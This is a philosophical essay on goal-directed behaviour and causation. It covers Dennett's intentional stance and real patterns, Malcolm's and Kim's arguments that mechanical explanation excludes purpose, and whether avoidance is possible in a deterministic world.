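The intentional stance works on some unlikely things. Dennett applied it to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about deciding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best route to the ground. He thought it hopeless to sort these into real believers and things that only behave like believers.

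Dennett preferred to describe a gradual scale, and saw no point on it at which real belief suddenly begins. A thermostat might have half a dozen very thin beliefs, but they are hardly about heat, since the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We could add a camera that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the device could do, and the more reasonable it becomes to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room.

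Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agreed with much of this but kept his condition that a goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. Thermostats fail this condition. A chemical explanation of an animal's movement is deeper and more precise than one that mentions food, so we need a reason to mention food at all, and Bennett thought this unity provides one. He advised Dennett to stop talking about stances, because such talk makes it sound as if we are free to see goals wherever we like.

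Dennett (1993) replied in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that one theorist's unifying concept may be another's inflated name for a list of reflexes. That is true, but his own 1991 test helps decide between the two. For a thermostat, "it closes the switch at 66 degrees" is as short as any description that mentions a goal. For a hare, a list of reflexes would be extremely long and would still omit situations nobody had yet observed. This supports Bennett's view of the thermostat, though it also makes the difference a matter of degree, as Dennett thought.

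The vending machine in Dennett's own example accepts American quarters and also Panamanian quarter-balboas, which it can't distinguish from quarters. In the United States, accepting a balboa is a mistake. If the owners move the machine to Panama, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Bennett objected that the machine has no goal to be mistaken about, since it never does anything in order to get a coin. Dennett agreed that it was an even worse example of a believer than a thermostat. He had chosen it because it was so simple that its errors obviously depend on what its users want. He then challenged his opponents to explain why more complicated cases are different.

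Lookup tables are harder to exclude. The sensing prey in the last section follows a rule about distance, but one could replace that rule with a table giving the prey's move for every combination of predator and prey positions. With 11 cells, the table needs 121 entries, and a prey that consulted it at every tick would behave exactly like the original, even after a push. The two prey have to count as the same under Dennett's definition, because it depends only on how predictable their behaviour is.

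But tables soon become impossibly large. A creature with 100 sensors, each either on or off, would need a table with 2 to the power of 100 entries, roughly a million trillion trillion. Ten more sensors would multiply that by 1,024. Dennett made the same point about designing complex systems in general, where a small increase in what a system has to deal with can make its internal complexity grow by orders of magnitude. Brains must therefore use something far more compact, and a hare's success in so many different situations is very good evidence that it isn't using a table. But if someone could build a big enough table, Dennett's definition would count it as a believer, and anyone who finds that absurd will want to add a condition on how the system works inside.

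### Real goals or a useful fiction

Dennett described the status of beliefs and desires differently at different times. In 1971 he wrote that his definition didn't require that intentional systems *really* have beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict their behaviour. Ten years later he called belief a "perfectly objective" phenomenon. But Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which he sketched an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though in practice we can't do without the words.

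In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to set out a middle position, which he called mild realism. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a piece of matter, but engineers need it. The centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock Dennett ever lost is defined just as exactly, but it is useless. Dennett thought it sensible to ask which of these two points beliefs resemble, and he concluded from their success in prediction that they are like centres of gravity.

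Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain, rather like sentences in a language of thought. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find patterns so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs, at least in science. Dennett thought both had gone beyond the evidence. A more detailed description of the brain would predict more, but it might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use.

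On Dennett's view, it is true that the hare wants to escape if describing it that way captures a real pattern in its behavior, whether or not anyone finds a separate desire in its brain. The description need not be exact. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, develops the comparison with noisy pictures into an argument that belief reports describe what someone believes without specifying its precise content. If so, we can say the hare believes a fox is near without deciding whether it has a concept of foxes or only of danger.

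Dennett accepted that attributions of belief depend partly on the observer. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. Both usually predict her correctly and treat their failures as noise, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison understated the difference, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. If both theories predict equally well in the long run, there may be no further fact about which one gives Ella's real beliefs.

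*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) argues that how far a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, while which description is best to use depends on the user's aims and abilities, including how many errors they can tolerate and how much calculation they can do. Even this choice may be less open than Dennett supposed. The Bactra Review's review of *Brainchildren*, one of his later collections, points to a method for building the smallest model that extracts all the predictive information in a statistical source. The reviewer added that nobody had yet proved there was only one such model, so Dennett could still be right. In either case, observers can disagree only within limits. Two of them might differ over whether a hare is fleeing from a fox or heading for cover, but one who thought it was trying to be eaten would soon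 find that their predictions failed.

### Whether goals depend on evolution

Dennett also held that we can't settle what an animal believes or wants without assuming something about what natural selection designed it to do. In 1993, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published criticisms by Bennett and by Jon Ringen, together with Dennett's reply.

Bennett pointed out that people understood one another's beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He considered an animal that catches flies but sometimes snaps at a bit of bark in the wind. To decide whether it mistakes the bark for a fly or just wants something small and dark, Dennett would look at why the behaviour evolved, while Bennett would watch what else the animal does. If it has other ways of catching flies, and ignores every other chance to eat bark, then it wants flies and mistook the bark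 for one.

Bennett gave evolution a different role. Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing, and now it can get food only by digging. Its past successes might be a coincidence, and then they would give us no reason to expect it to dig. But if its ancestors survived because they had many mechanisms for getting food, we can expect it to have others we haven't seen. Learning would justify the same prediction, so the animal must have evolved or learned, but need not have done both.

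According to Dennett, Ringen offered him a choice between biologists who explain purpose away through the mechanical process of natural selection and Bennett, whom Ringen took to believe in real purposes that nothing simpler can explain. Dennett refused to choose. He argued that explanations of evolution and of behaviour are of the same kind and differ mainly in timescale. A perfectly goal-directed system, which would always find the appropriate response, is an ideal like a frictionless bearing. Natural selection falls short of this ideal because the right variation may not turn up. Engineers also fall short, since some are stuck in their habits and miss the obvious solution.

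Dennett agreed with Bennett that evolution or learning could support predictions about new behaviour, and couldn't see how this differed from what he had been saying. But Bennett uses this history only to explain why a pattern is likely to continue, while for Dennett it also helps determine which goal the animal has. Bennett's view is better. An exact copy of the hare that came into existence by chance this morning would dodge foxes just as well and for the same immediate reasons, and it would be odd to deny that it was trying to escape. Bennett's view also allows a machine to have a goal without any evolutionary past.

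von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects to the other half of Dennett's comparison. He agrees that the physical stance misses the patterns in natural selection but thinks the intentional stance is more than they require. Talking about what "Mother Nature" believes adds nothing, since she just does what she "desires".

### The ultra-scientist

A more recent thought experiment is about whether an "ultra-scientist" who knows only physics, and has no intuitions about minds, would ever have reason to invent the concepts of belief and goal. If a child hides a marble and someone moves it while the child is away, the ultra-scientist can ask where the child-shaped object will move, but she can't understand the question of where the child will look for the marble.

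A scientist studies an unfamiliar blob. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes within five seconds. The chutes are 10 cm apart, and a line on the floor separates the two sides. The blob starts from the same place every time, and in over 90% of trials it is under the correct chute by the five-second mark. The scientist knows the blob's top speed and where it starts and ends, but not what it does in between.

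Suppose the line is midway between the chutes and the blob never exceeds 2 cm per second. After three seconds, the blob has two seconds left, in which it can travel at most 4 cm. The left chute is 5 cm from the line, so if the ball is going to come out on the left, the blob must already be on the left. The scientist has used a later event to predict an earlier one, but this doesn't require the future to act on the past or to be open. The ball's release reliably determines which chute it will leave by, but the slope is so uneven that the releases leading to the left chute form a long list with no obvious order, so it is much shorter to say that the blob goes where the ball will come out.

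So far the blob seems to have a goal but no beliefs, and it might simply be drawn to the ball as if by a magnet. The scientist then changes the experiment so that a lead-lined box closes around the slope after the ball's release, and she switches on a magnetic field inside the box that diverts the ball from the left chute to the right. The apparatus hangs in a vacuum, so she has good reason to think that no trace of the change can reach the blob. She predicts that the blob will go left, as it would have without the magnet, and it does. The blob does what would have put it under the ball if the world had been as it normally is. This pattern is very like the rule that agents do what would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true, and the scientist has reached it from observed regularities and limits on what can affect what.

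The argument gives conditions under which it makes sense to reason in this way. It isn't meant to show that these are the only such conditions, or that the blob contains anything like a belief. It also reveals a weakness in Dennett's contest. A Martian who could only calculate forwards, one instant at a time, would be just as amazed by a human who glanced at a rugged slope, saw nothing for a rolling rock to get stuck on, and predicted that the rock would cross a line halfway down. So amazement at a short cut doesn't show that the short cut involves beliefs or goals. The blob provides better evidence, because the scientist has to consider a non-actual situation to predict where it goes after the magnet is on. A critic could accept all this and still say that the blob's physical parts cause all of its movement and its goal causes none.

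## Whether a full mechanical explanation excludes an explanation by goals

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm would agree with that critic. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), he argued that if physiology can completely explain how our bodies move, nobody ever does anything for a purpose. He wrote about people, but his definition of mechanism covers every organism with a nervous system, so the argument applies to hares too.

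### The man on the ladder

The wind has blown a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder. We would normally say that he climbs because he wants his hat back and believes he needs the ladder to reach it. Malcolm argued that this can't be true if mechanism is:

1. If mechanism is true, some physiological theory gives sufficient conditions for every movement of the man's body, apart from those that outside forces cause. Its laws have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in state q, it makes movement m", and they never mention desires or purposes.
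2. So, given the state of his nerves, he would have moved up the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. But if he climbed because he wanted his hat, he would not have moved like that without wanting it.
4. So he did not climb because he wanted his hat. The same goes for every other movement that anyone makes.
5. Desires that never affect behaviour are not desires at all. So if mechanism is true, nobody has any.

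The last step depends on what "want" means. Suppose a man wants his hat, believes that only climbing will get it, and has nothing to stop him, such as a fear of heights or a suspicion that someone will take the ladder away. Then he will climb, and if he stays on the ground, we conclude that he didn't really want the hat. Malcolm takes this principle to be true because of what the words mean, whereas experiments have to establish a physiological law. Discoveries about nerves could not refute the principle, though they could show that it never applies to anyone.

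Malcolm also inferred that physiology can't be more basic than explanation by purpose, since a truth about meaning can't depend on a law of nature. But even if the link between wanting and doing holds whatever the physiology, this particular man's wanting his hat still depends on the state of his brain. Similarly, a square tile has four corners by definition, but whether a particular tile is square depends on how someone cut it.

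Step 2 is open to question. The exact contour of a key is sufficient to open a lock, and a complete account of how the pins move would never need the word "fits". Yet the lock would not have opened if the key hadn't fitted, because a key that didn't fit would have had a different contour. Similarly, if the man had not wanted his hat, his nerves might have been in a different state. Alvin Goldman made this point soon after Malcolm's paper appeared. He agreed that a desire normally causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it, but he denied that a sufficient physiological cause makes the desire unnecessary.

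Malcolm had anticipated replies of this kind and considered three ways of tying the man's intention to his physiology. The first is that the intention is a state of his brain. Malcolm thought it meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain, and saw no hope of explaining how having an intention and being in a neural state could be the same property. The second, epiphenomenalism, is that the intention is a by-product of the brain state that causes the climbing. Malcolm objected that everyone might then always intend the opposite of what they did, which is absurd. The third is to define the intention by the behaviour. But a man may intend to climb and then stop because he thinks he will look ridiculous, and any list of such exceptions would have to mention other desires and beliefs.

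His objections to the by-product view and the behavioural definition are good, but he left out functionalism, the view that a brain state counts as wanting the hat because of what causes it and what it causes. Seeing the hat blow away produces the state, and the state leads to climbing when there is a ladder. On this view the desire needs no location of its own, just as a key's fitting its lock is not an extra part of the key, and a state regularly connected with the opposite behaviour would be a different desire.

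### Asserting that mechanism is true

Malcolm next tried to show that mechanism rules out all intentional action. Someone may paint a wall for no particular purpose, but he still dips the brush in order to paint. So if nobody acts for a purpose, nobody intentionally paints a wall. Nobody states anything either, because stating something requires uttering a sentence intentionally. Anyone who asserts that mechanism is true would therefore be a counterexample to it.

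Malcolm compared asserting mechanism to announcing that one is unconscious. A man who makes that announcement shows that it is false, but somebody else could truly say that he is unconscious. Nobody can do the same for mechanism, because it applies to every speaker. A mechanist would also have no rational grounds for believing in mechanism, since on Malcolm's view nobody in a mechanistic world says or does anything for a reason. The mechanist could avoid these problems only by exempting himself, which Malcolm regarded as a kind of solipsism.

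Malcolm thought mechanism could have been true and that science ought to be able to confirm it. He therefore did not conclude that it is false, and was left with what he called a "harsh, and perhaps insoluble, antinomy". An easier way out is to give up step 2. People obviously do assert things, and it is up to physiologists to find out whether nerve cells follow complete laws. If an argument implies that a discovery about nerve cells could show that nobody had ever said anything, one of its premises is probably wrong. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and hoped that someone would convincingly defend their compatibility.

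Malcolm did not accept that the two kinds of explanation are compatible, partly because of how behaviour looks when we imagine its physiology. A neurologist might, for example, predict every leg movement of a small boy running after a ball without considering where the ball was, or even make him run by altering the states of his brain. Malcolm thought that if we saw enough of this, we would stop regarding other people's behaviour as purposive.

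But predicting the boy's movements is very different from controlling them. The neurologist who only predicts can ignore the ball because light from it has already affected the boy's brain. If the ball had bounced left, his brain would have been in a different state and he would have run left. When the neurologist controls him, the boy goes wherever he is sent, even if the ball is somewhere else. The same processes might occur in his brain in both cases, as Malcolm supposed, but moving the ball would show the difference, just as moving the predator's starting point distinguished the sensing prey from the clockwork prey.

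### Mechanism without determinism

Malcolm called mechanism a special application of determinism, but his argument doesn't need determinism. In *Free Will*, a collection that includes Malcolm's paper, Watson (1982) distinguishes the familiar worry that nobody in a deterministic world could have done otherwise from Malcolm's worry that a complete mechanical explanation leaves nothing for purposes to explain.

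If the laws of physiology give the man on the ground a 70% chance of climbing and a 30% chance of staying where he is, both futures are possible. But the complete account of those odds still mentions only nerve cells, so if his desire had no role in explaining his behavior under the deterministic theory, it has none here either. Watson concluded that a probabilistic mechanism would displace purposes "just as much (or little)" as a deterministic one. Ted Honderich had remarked that he couldn't blame a corkscrew for what it did, because it couldn't have done anything else. Watson replied that random malfunctions would make no difference, because a corkscrew has no purposes.

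In *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander describes determinism as a thesis about how events occur and mechanism as a thesis about how we can explain them, and holds that determinism implies mechanism but not the reverse. On Dennett's definition, however, determinism doesn't imply mechanism. There could be a world in which a basic law linked desires to movements without exception. Only one future would ever be possible there, but no complete explanation of the movements could leave out the desires. Watson notes that many philosophers doubt that words like "intention" could appear in strict laws, and would expect any deterministic laws of behaviour to be mechanistic. But determinism alone doesn't establish that those laws would be mechanistic.

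Finding randomness in a hare's brain would not help show that its goals explain its behavior. In a version of Conway's Game of Life where each cell had a tiny chance of breaking the rule, more than one future would be possible, but the cells and the odds would still explain everything that happened.

### Dennett's reply

Dennett answered Malcolm in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973). He began with cases in which a mechanical explanation does displace a purposive one. In one, a man seems normal except that he never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain that explains the omission, which rules out both other explanations.

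Dennett thought such cases mislead us because they involve breakdowns with simple causes. We mostly look for a physical explanation when something has gone wrong, so we come to associate physical explanations with irrationality. Suppose someone asks whether a calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. If it is a reliable make, you can multiply the numbers yourself and say yes. If they have just dropped it, you can no longer assume that it works, so you examine the circuits instead. In doing so, you assume neither that it will calculate correctly nor that it won't. You may well find that it has to display 108, which is still the right answer.

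Alasdair MacIntyre argued that rational behaviour can't have sufficient physical causes, because a new argument or new information can change it. Dennett replied that arguments have physical effects too: they set the air in motion, move the eardrum and change the brain. Even if a causal chain led to someone's decision, we might have talked him out of it, because talking to him would have altered the chain. Whether behaviour is rational depends on the kind of causal chain that produces it. If you creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch, but not in order to do as you asked.

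Dennett also addressed the claim that a mechanical system must be too rigid to be rational. The digger wasp *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times. Dennett accepted that any finite mechanism must have some limits of this kind, so human beings can't be perfectly rational. But calling the wasp "merely" mechanical seems fair because her routine is so short, and the word has much less force when applied to someone whose control system takes twenty volumes to describe.

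Strander doubts that this was MacIntyre's argument. On his reading, MacIntyre confused two senses of "determine". Responsiveness to reasons determines whether behaviour counts as rational, in the sense of defining it, but that doesn't show that nothing else determines the behaviour in the sense of causing it. Strander compares this to defining a good roll of two dice as one that scores over seven, and then inferring that a good roll can't have come about at random. This is a better answer to what MacIntyre wrote, and Dennett could have used it to reach the same conclusion, that behaviour can both respond to reasons and have sufficient physical causes.

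Dennett partly agreed with Malcolm about assertion. People can't treat everyone, including themselves, as mere mechanisms, because holding and defending a view involves treating someone as rational. This limits the attitudes people can adopt, but it doesn't show that mechanism is false of them.

### Two ways of predicting

The calculator shows that a mechanical prediction and a rational one can agree, but not that both give the reason for what happens. One person can predict a storm from a falling barometer and another from the movement of air masses, and both may be right every time, but the barometer has no effect on the weather. Malcolm could likewise say that "He wants his hat" may be an excellent basis for predicting that the man will climb the ladder, even if the wanting doesn't cause him to climb it.

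In 1973 Dennett had little reply to this, because he still held that the intentional stance can work whether or not the system really has beliefs. Puttergill's *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered* (1997) argues that Dennett made the two kinds of explanation compatible only by weakening one of them. When we blame Josephine for smashing a Ming vase out of spite, we mean that her spite led her to do it. If she had an epileptic seizure at that moment, we withdraw the blame, even if she was also spiteful. An explanation that only makes her behaviour look reasonable doesn't distinguish the two cases.

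This is a fair criticism of the 1973 paper. Dennett's later test for real patterns helps a little, because it gives an objective sense in which the man's desire for his hat is real. But the barometer's readings also form a real pattern. To answer Malcolm, one has to show that the desire makes a difference to the climbing.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reopened the debate between Malcolm and Goldman in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993). He defended the principle that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. He also held that an explanation is correct only if it names a real cause, so he could not accept two explanations just because both are useful.

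Kim argued that if a physiological event is sufficient for the man's climbing, the climbing should occur whether or not anything else does, so his belief and desire are irrelevant to it. The desire could be a second sufficient cause, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either would have killed him, but it is hard to believe that every action has two separate causes that happen to coincide.

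That leaves the possibility that the desire isn't independent of the physiology. *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) describes how Kim changed his mind about such cases. In the 1980s he allowed that a mental event could be a cause if it depended on a physical event that was sufficient for the effect. By 2005 he regarded this as "a gimmick with no meaning", since the physical event causes the effect by itself. Moore extends the stricter view from causes to explanations. If changes in neural connections completely explain why someone sleeps, then on this principle we can drop the explanation that she was tired.

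The principle seems to exclude too much. If a sufficient explanation at a lower level excludes every explanation above it, then an explanation by the atoms in the man's nerves excludes one by his nerve cells, and Malcolm's physiological theory explains nothing either.

### The pigeon and the hare

An example Stephen Yablo devised in 1992 shows where the reasoning goes wrong. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was red, or because it was scarlet?

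| Target | Scarlet? | Red? | Does Sophie peck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | yes | yes | yes |
| Crimson | no | yes | yes |
| Blue | no | no | no |

The target's being scarlet was sufficient for her to peck, since everything scarlet is red. By Kim's reasoning, its redness should then be irrelevant. But the table suggests that its redness was relevant, because she would still have pecked at another shade of red and would not have pecked if the target hadn't been red. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo held that "red" is at least the better answer, and also made the stronger claim that in this case "red" is true and "scarlet" is false. The weaker claim is enough to answer Kim, because it already means that the target's being scarlet doesn't exclude its being red as an explanation.

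James Woodward, a philosopher of science, holds roughly that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, apply a similar idea to Kim's argument. On their account, a cause is what makes the difference. A property F makes the difference to G if two things hold:

- if F were present, G would be present;
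- if F were absent, G would be absent.

To test the second condition, we consider the situations without F that are most like the actual one. For "scarlet", these are presumably situations where the target is a slightly different shade of red and the pigeon still pecks, so the condition fails. The answer might change if the only other targets in the laboratory were blue. It also depends on the pigeon's training. A pigeon that pecks only at scarlet would not have pecked at crimson, so for that pigeon "scarlet" is right and "red" is too broad.

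When the hare flees, its brain is in some exact state N, specified down to the timing of every nerve impulse, and we can grant that N is sufficient for its running. The most similar alternative to N is a state in which one cell fires a thousandth of a second later. In that state, the hare would still have been trying to escape and would still have run. If the hare had not been trying to escape, perhaps because it took the fox for something harmless, it would have gone on grazing. So its trying to escape, rather than its being in exactly state N, made the difference to whether it ran.

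The hare's goal of escaping doesn't explain why its left hind foot landed exactly where it did, because a hare that wanted just as much to escape could have put its foot an inch further on. The details of its nerves and muscles explain the exact spot. The two explanations don't compete, because they account for different facts about the same run. Neither requires an open future, because the alternatives have different starting conditions, like the rows of the predator table.

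The goal doesn't always pass the test, which is why List and Menzies treat the exclusion principle as true in some cases and false in others. Dennett's patient would have said "father" if he hadn't had the lesion, but he still wouldn't have said it if he had only lacked any hatred of his father. The lesion, not the supposed desire, therefore made the difference. In cases like the hare's, the goal excludes the exact physical state as the cause.

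The reply shows that a goal can be a cause, but not that any particular animal has a goal. We still need evidence of that from varying the conditions, as Bennett recommended. Without it, "trying to escape" might be just a label for a long list of brain states with nothing else in common.

*Malcolm's Argument*, a paper from the philosophy department at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, extends Malcolm's reasoning to machines. On this reasoning, no machine could act autonomously, because every movement of a machine has a complete mechanical explanation. The pigeon example applies here too. A chess program that declines to take a knight would still have declined if its voltages had been slightly different, but it would have taken the knight if it had not found the line that loses the rook.

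A defender of Kim can reject this account of causation and hold that a cause must produce its effect, as one billiard ball moves another by hitting it, and not just make a difference to it. Nerve impulses make the hare's muscles contract, and its goal adds no further push, so on this view the goal is at best a useful summary of the real causes. But Malcolm himself used the difference-making test when he wrote that if B causes C, then C would not have occurred without B. Kim, too, originally argued that the climbing would have occurred without the belief and desire. If the hare would have stayed where it was had it not been trying to escape, their arguments fail in its case, whichever account of causation is right.

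## What it takes to avoid something when only one future is possible

Even if the hare ran because it was trying to escape, it may not have avoided anything, because avoiding something takes a real threat as well as a goal. A hare that bolts from a rustle in the grass is also trying to escape, but if the rustle was only the wind, there was no capture to avoid. When only one future is possible, there seems to be no real threat either.

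Dennett thought that it doesn't disappear. The argument from avoidance, in the second chapter of *Freedom Evolves*, goes like this:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So some deterministic worlds contain avoided outcomes, which are things that did not happen because something acted so as to escape them.
3. Every avoided outcome is avoidable, or "evitable", Dennett's word for the opposite of inevitable.
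4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Most of Steward's criticism concerns the later steps, which depend on what could have happened and on what "inevitable" means. She grants step 1 for the sake of argument, though by the end of her paper she has doubts about it too. Step 1 is only the claim that some possible deterministic world contains an avoider, so one good example would establish it.

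### Designed and evolved avoiders

Dennett begins with patterns that hackers built in the Game of Life. One hacker he quotes had to stop a glider from hitting the fading debris of an earlier reaction. There was no room for an ordinary eater, so the hacker used two small stationary patterns instead.

The hacker avoided the collision here by foreseeing it and choosing parts that would prevent it, but the hacker is outside the Life world. The two stationary patterns inside it protect the construction only as a lightning rod protects a house. Step 1 requires an avoider inside the deterministic world that does its own avoiding.

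Dennett's answer was that natural selection can do the hacker's work from inside the world. In his story, as Fischer (2003) describes it in a review of the book, simple organisms in a deterministic world gradually evolve into creatures that respond to reasons and make choices. An important step comes when some of them can think about possible threats and choose how to escape them. This ability plainly helps them survive, so selection favours it.

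*Daniel Dennett's Choice*, a hostile review, complains that Dennett never explains how squirrels that avoid things arose from rocks that don't. A history of life would need that explanation, but step 1 is only about what a deterministic world could contain, so a story is enough if nothing in it conflicts with determinism. Fischer wonders why Dennett trusts his own evolutionary stories when he is so suspicious of other philosophers' thought experiments, and this story is indeed a thought experiment too. Mutation is the only part of it that might seem to need an open future, but it doesn't need one, since computer simulations of evolution usually take their mutations from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic program.

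Researchers have since come closer to an actual example. *Lenia* is a relative of Conway's Life in which each cell can have any value between 0 and 1. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) describes an automated search for Lenia rules and starting patterns that produce something able to move around and survive among obstacles. Such patterns are hard to find by accident. The moving patterns people had found by hand, including Lenia's own glider, hold together when undisturbed but often die when they hit an obstacle.

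The patterns from the search are better candidates than an eater, because they travel and stay intact in places that would destroy their predecessors. But a pattern registers an obstacle only through what the obstacle does to its shape, so it can't avoid touching the obstacle, though it may avoid breaking up. To find out whether it is responding to information or is just tough, one would have to interfere with the information. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports experiments of this kind, in which four moving Lenia patterns faced "informational occlusions" rather than only solid barriers, to see where such patterns belong on a spectrum of agency.

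### Crossing a field in a thunderstorm

Dennett made the stronger claim that determinism is good for avoiders. In his interview with Reason, he gave the example of having to cross a field during a lightning storm. If the lightning is deterministic, you have some hope of finding out when it will strike and timing your run, but you have no such hope if it is random. He made the same point to the sociologist Laurie Taylor (2003), in *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells*. He said that people can avoid more than other animals can because they know more and so see further ahead, and that the predictability science provides therefore makes more things evitable.

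Foresight helps, but it depends on predictability, which determinism doesn't guarantee. The exact moment of a lightning strike may be as hard to forecast as the path of the ball on the billiard table with the obstacle. Even if strikes were random, you could still wait for the storm to pass, since storms are easy to see. Dennett partly admitted this in the same interview when he said that we could do nothing about the effects of our genes on disease if they were "chaotic, let alone random". Chaos in the technical sense is deterministic, so his example concedes that determinism alone doesn't make something avoidable.

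So the lightning example shows that avoiders need reliable patterns, which a deterministic world may well have. It doesn't establish Dennett's claim to the interviewer that we have more freedom if determinism is true. The example still helps his case, because it means that the hare benefits from anticipating what the fox will do next even if the fox could do nothing else.

### Conrad and the baseball

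Dennett's invented critic Conrad objects that real avoidance turns something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen. Nothing in a Life world ever does this, because the starting grid and the rule determine everything that was going to happen.

Dennett replied with the example of a baseball thrown at your head, which you see and duck. In the book, he says that the ball was "never really going to" hit you, because light bouncing off it triggered the avoidance system that evolution had built into you. In the interview, he says that it was going to hit you until you saw it and ducked. The phrase "going to" has two meanings, so these statements only seem to contradict each other.

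Sometimes "it was going to happen" means that it lay in the future. In that sense, the ball you ducked was never going to hit you. Conrad's definition then requires you to remove an event from the future, which nobody could do in any world. If it is true at noon that the ball will hit you a second later, then it hits you, so if you duck in time, it was not true at noon. Even if the future were open, and ducking cut the ball's chance of hitting you from 60% to zero, you would not have removed an event from the future. Because the definition rules out avoidance in every world, Conrad can't use it to show that determinism is what rules it out.

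At other times, the phrase describes where things are heading. A bus that broke down in Wakefield was going to Leeds, although it never got there. In this sense, the ball was going to hit you, because it was heading for your face and only missed because you ducked. Dennett applied the same idea to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. When he was asked whether it had been going to happen ever since the Big Bang, he said that no trajectory had guaranteed it regardless of what people did. If Kennedy had overslept, for instance, it would not have happened as it did.

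Conrad can instead make a more modest demand, that being hit must have been a genuine possibility with everything exactly as it was. This is a substantial claim about what "avoidable" requires, and it belongs to the dispute over the later steps. Before people say that someone dodged a ball, they ordinarily check whether the ball would otherwise have hit the person, not whether it could have done so with everything exactly as it was.

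### Supposing that you had not ducked

"The ball would have hit you if you had not ducked" is a counterfactual. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together guarantee that you duck. To suppose that you don't, we have to imagine that the past was different or that something broke a law.

Suppose a cell in Life is live at move 100, and we want to know what would have happened if it had been dead. We could look for another starting grid that leads to the same grid at move 100 except for that one cell. There may not be one, because mathematicians have shown that some Life grids can't arise from any earlier grid. Or we could switch the cell off by hand at move 100 and let the game continue. This breaks the rule once, in one cell, but what happens afterwards is still definite, because the rule gives a next grid for every grid, however it came about.

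Switching the cell by hand is close to what the American philosopher David Lewis recommended in the 1970s. To evaluate the claim about the ball, he would have us consider a world that matches ours exactly until just before you duck. Then some nerve cells do something slightly different from what our laws require, and you stay upright. Our laws hold from then on, so the ball keeps coming and hits you. Lewis called the departure from our laws a small miracle, though it doesn't break the laws of the imagined world.

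The other choice is to keep the laws and let the past differ. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the artificial intelligence researcher Drescher (2009) gives an example in which the difference goes back a billion years. Call a state of the universe a P-state if the laws of physics imply that exactly a billion years later Drescher's right hand is up. In a deterministic universe, if he raises his hand now, the universe was in a P-state a billion years ago, and if he keeps it down, it wasn't. The past state would have been different if he had acted differently, even though he doesn't change or cause it.

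In the baseball example, the two methods give the same answer. If we choose an altered past in which the only visible difference is that you were looking the other way, the ball hits you in that case too. The choice of method matters much more when philosophers ask what someone *could* have done.

### Which worlds to compare

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, give a more general method. They define a possible world as a function that assigns a value to every point of space at every moment, 1 if there is matter there and 0 if there isn't. They know that real physics is more complicated, but the definition fits Life almost exactly, since a complete history of a Life grid assigns 1 or 0 to every cell at every step.

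A counterfactual then compares worlds within some set, X. "If you had tripped Arthur, he would have fallen" is true if Arthur falls in every world in X where you trip him. Everything depends on which worlds are in X, and Taylor and Dennett offer two loose guidelines:

- X should include worlds where you trip Arthur and worlds where you don't, and worlds where he falls and worlds where he doesn't.
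- Apart from that, the worlds in X should be very similar to the actual one.

Evaluating the claim "If the sun hadn't risen this morning, I would have overslept" requires a stranger set of possible worlds, because the sun must fail to rise in some of them.

For the baseball, X contains worlds in which you duck and worlds in which you don't, all with much the same throw. You would have been hit if, in every world in X,

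not ducking → being hit.

If determinism is true, no two worlds with our laws can match completely at one moment and differ later. X can still contain worlds that differ slightly at the start, just as the predator table could have six rows.

The first guideline deals with a problem that the philosopher Kit Fine raised for Lewis in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, but a world in which he presses it and a wire fails is far more like ours than one in which the war happens. Similarly, if you stay upright and a sudden gust blows the ball aside, your nose ends up as it actually did, so that world may resemble ours more than one in which the ball breaks your nose. Taylor and Dennett reply that X has to include worlds where the disaster happens, however large a difference it makes, and that we shouldn't add gusts or wire failures to prevent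 it.

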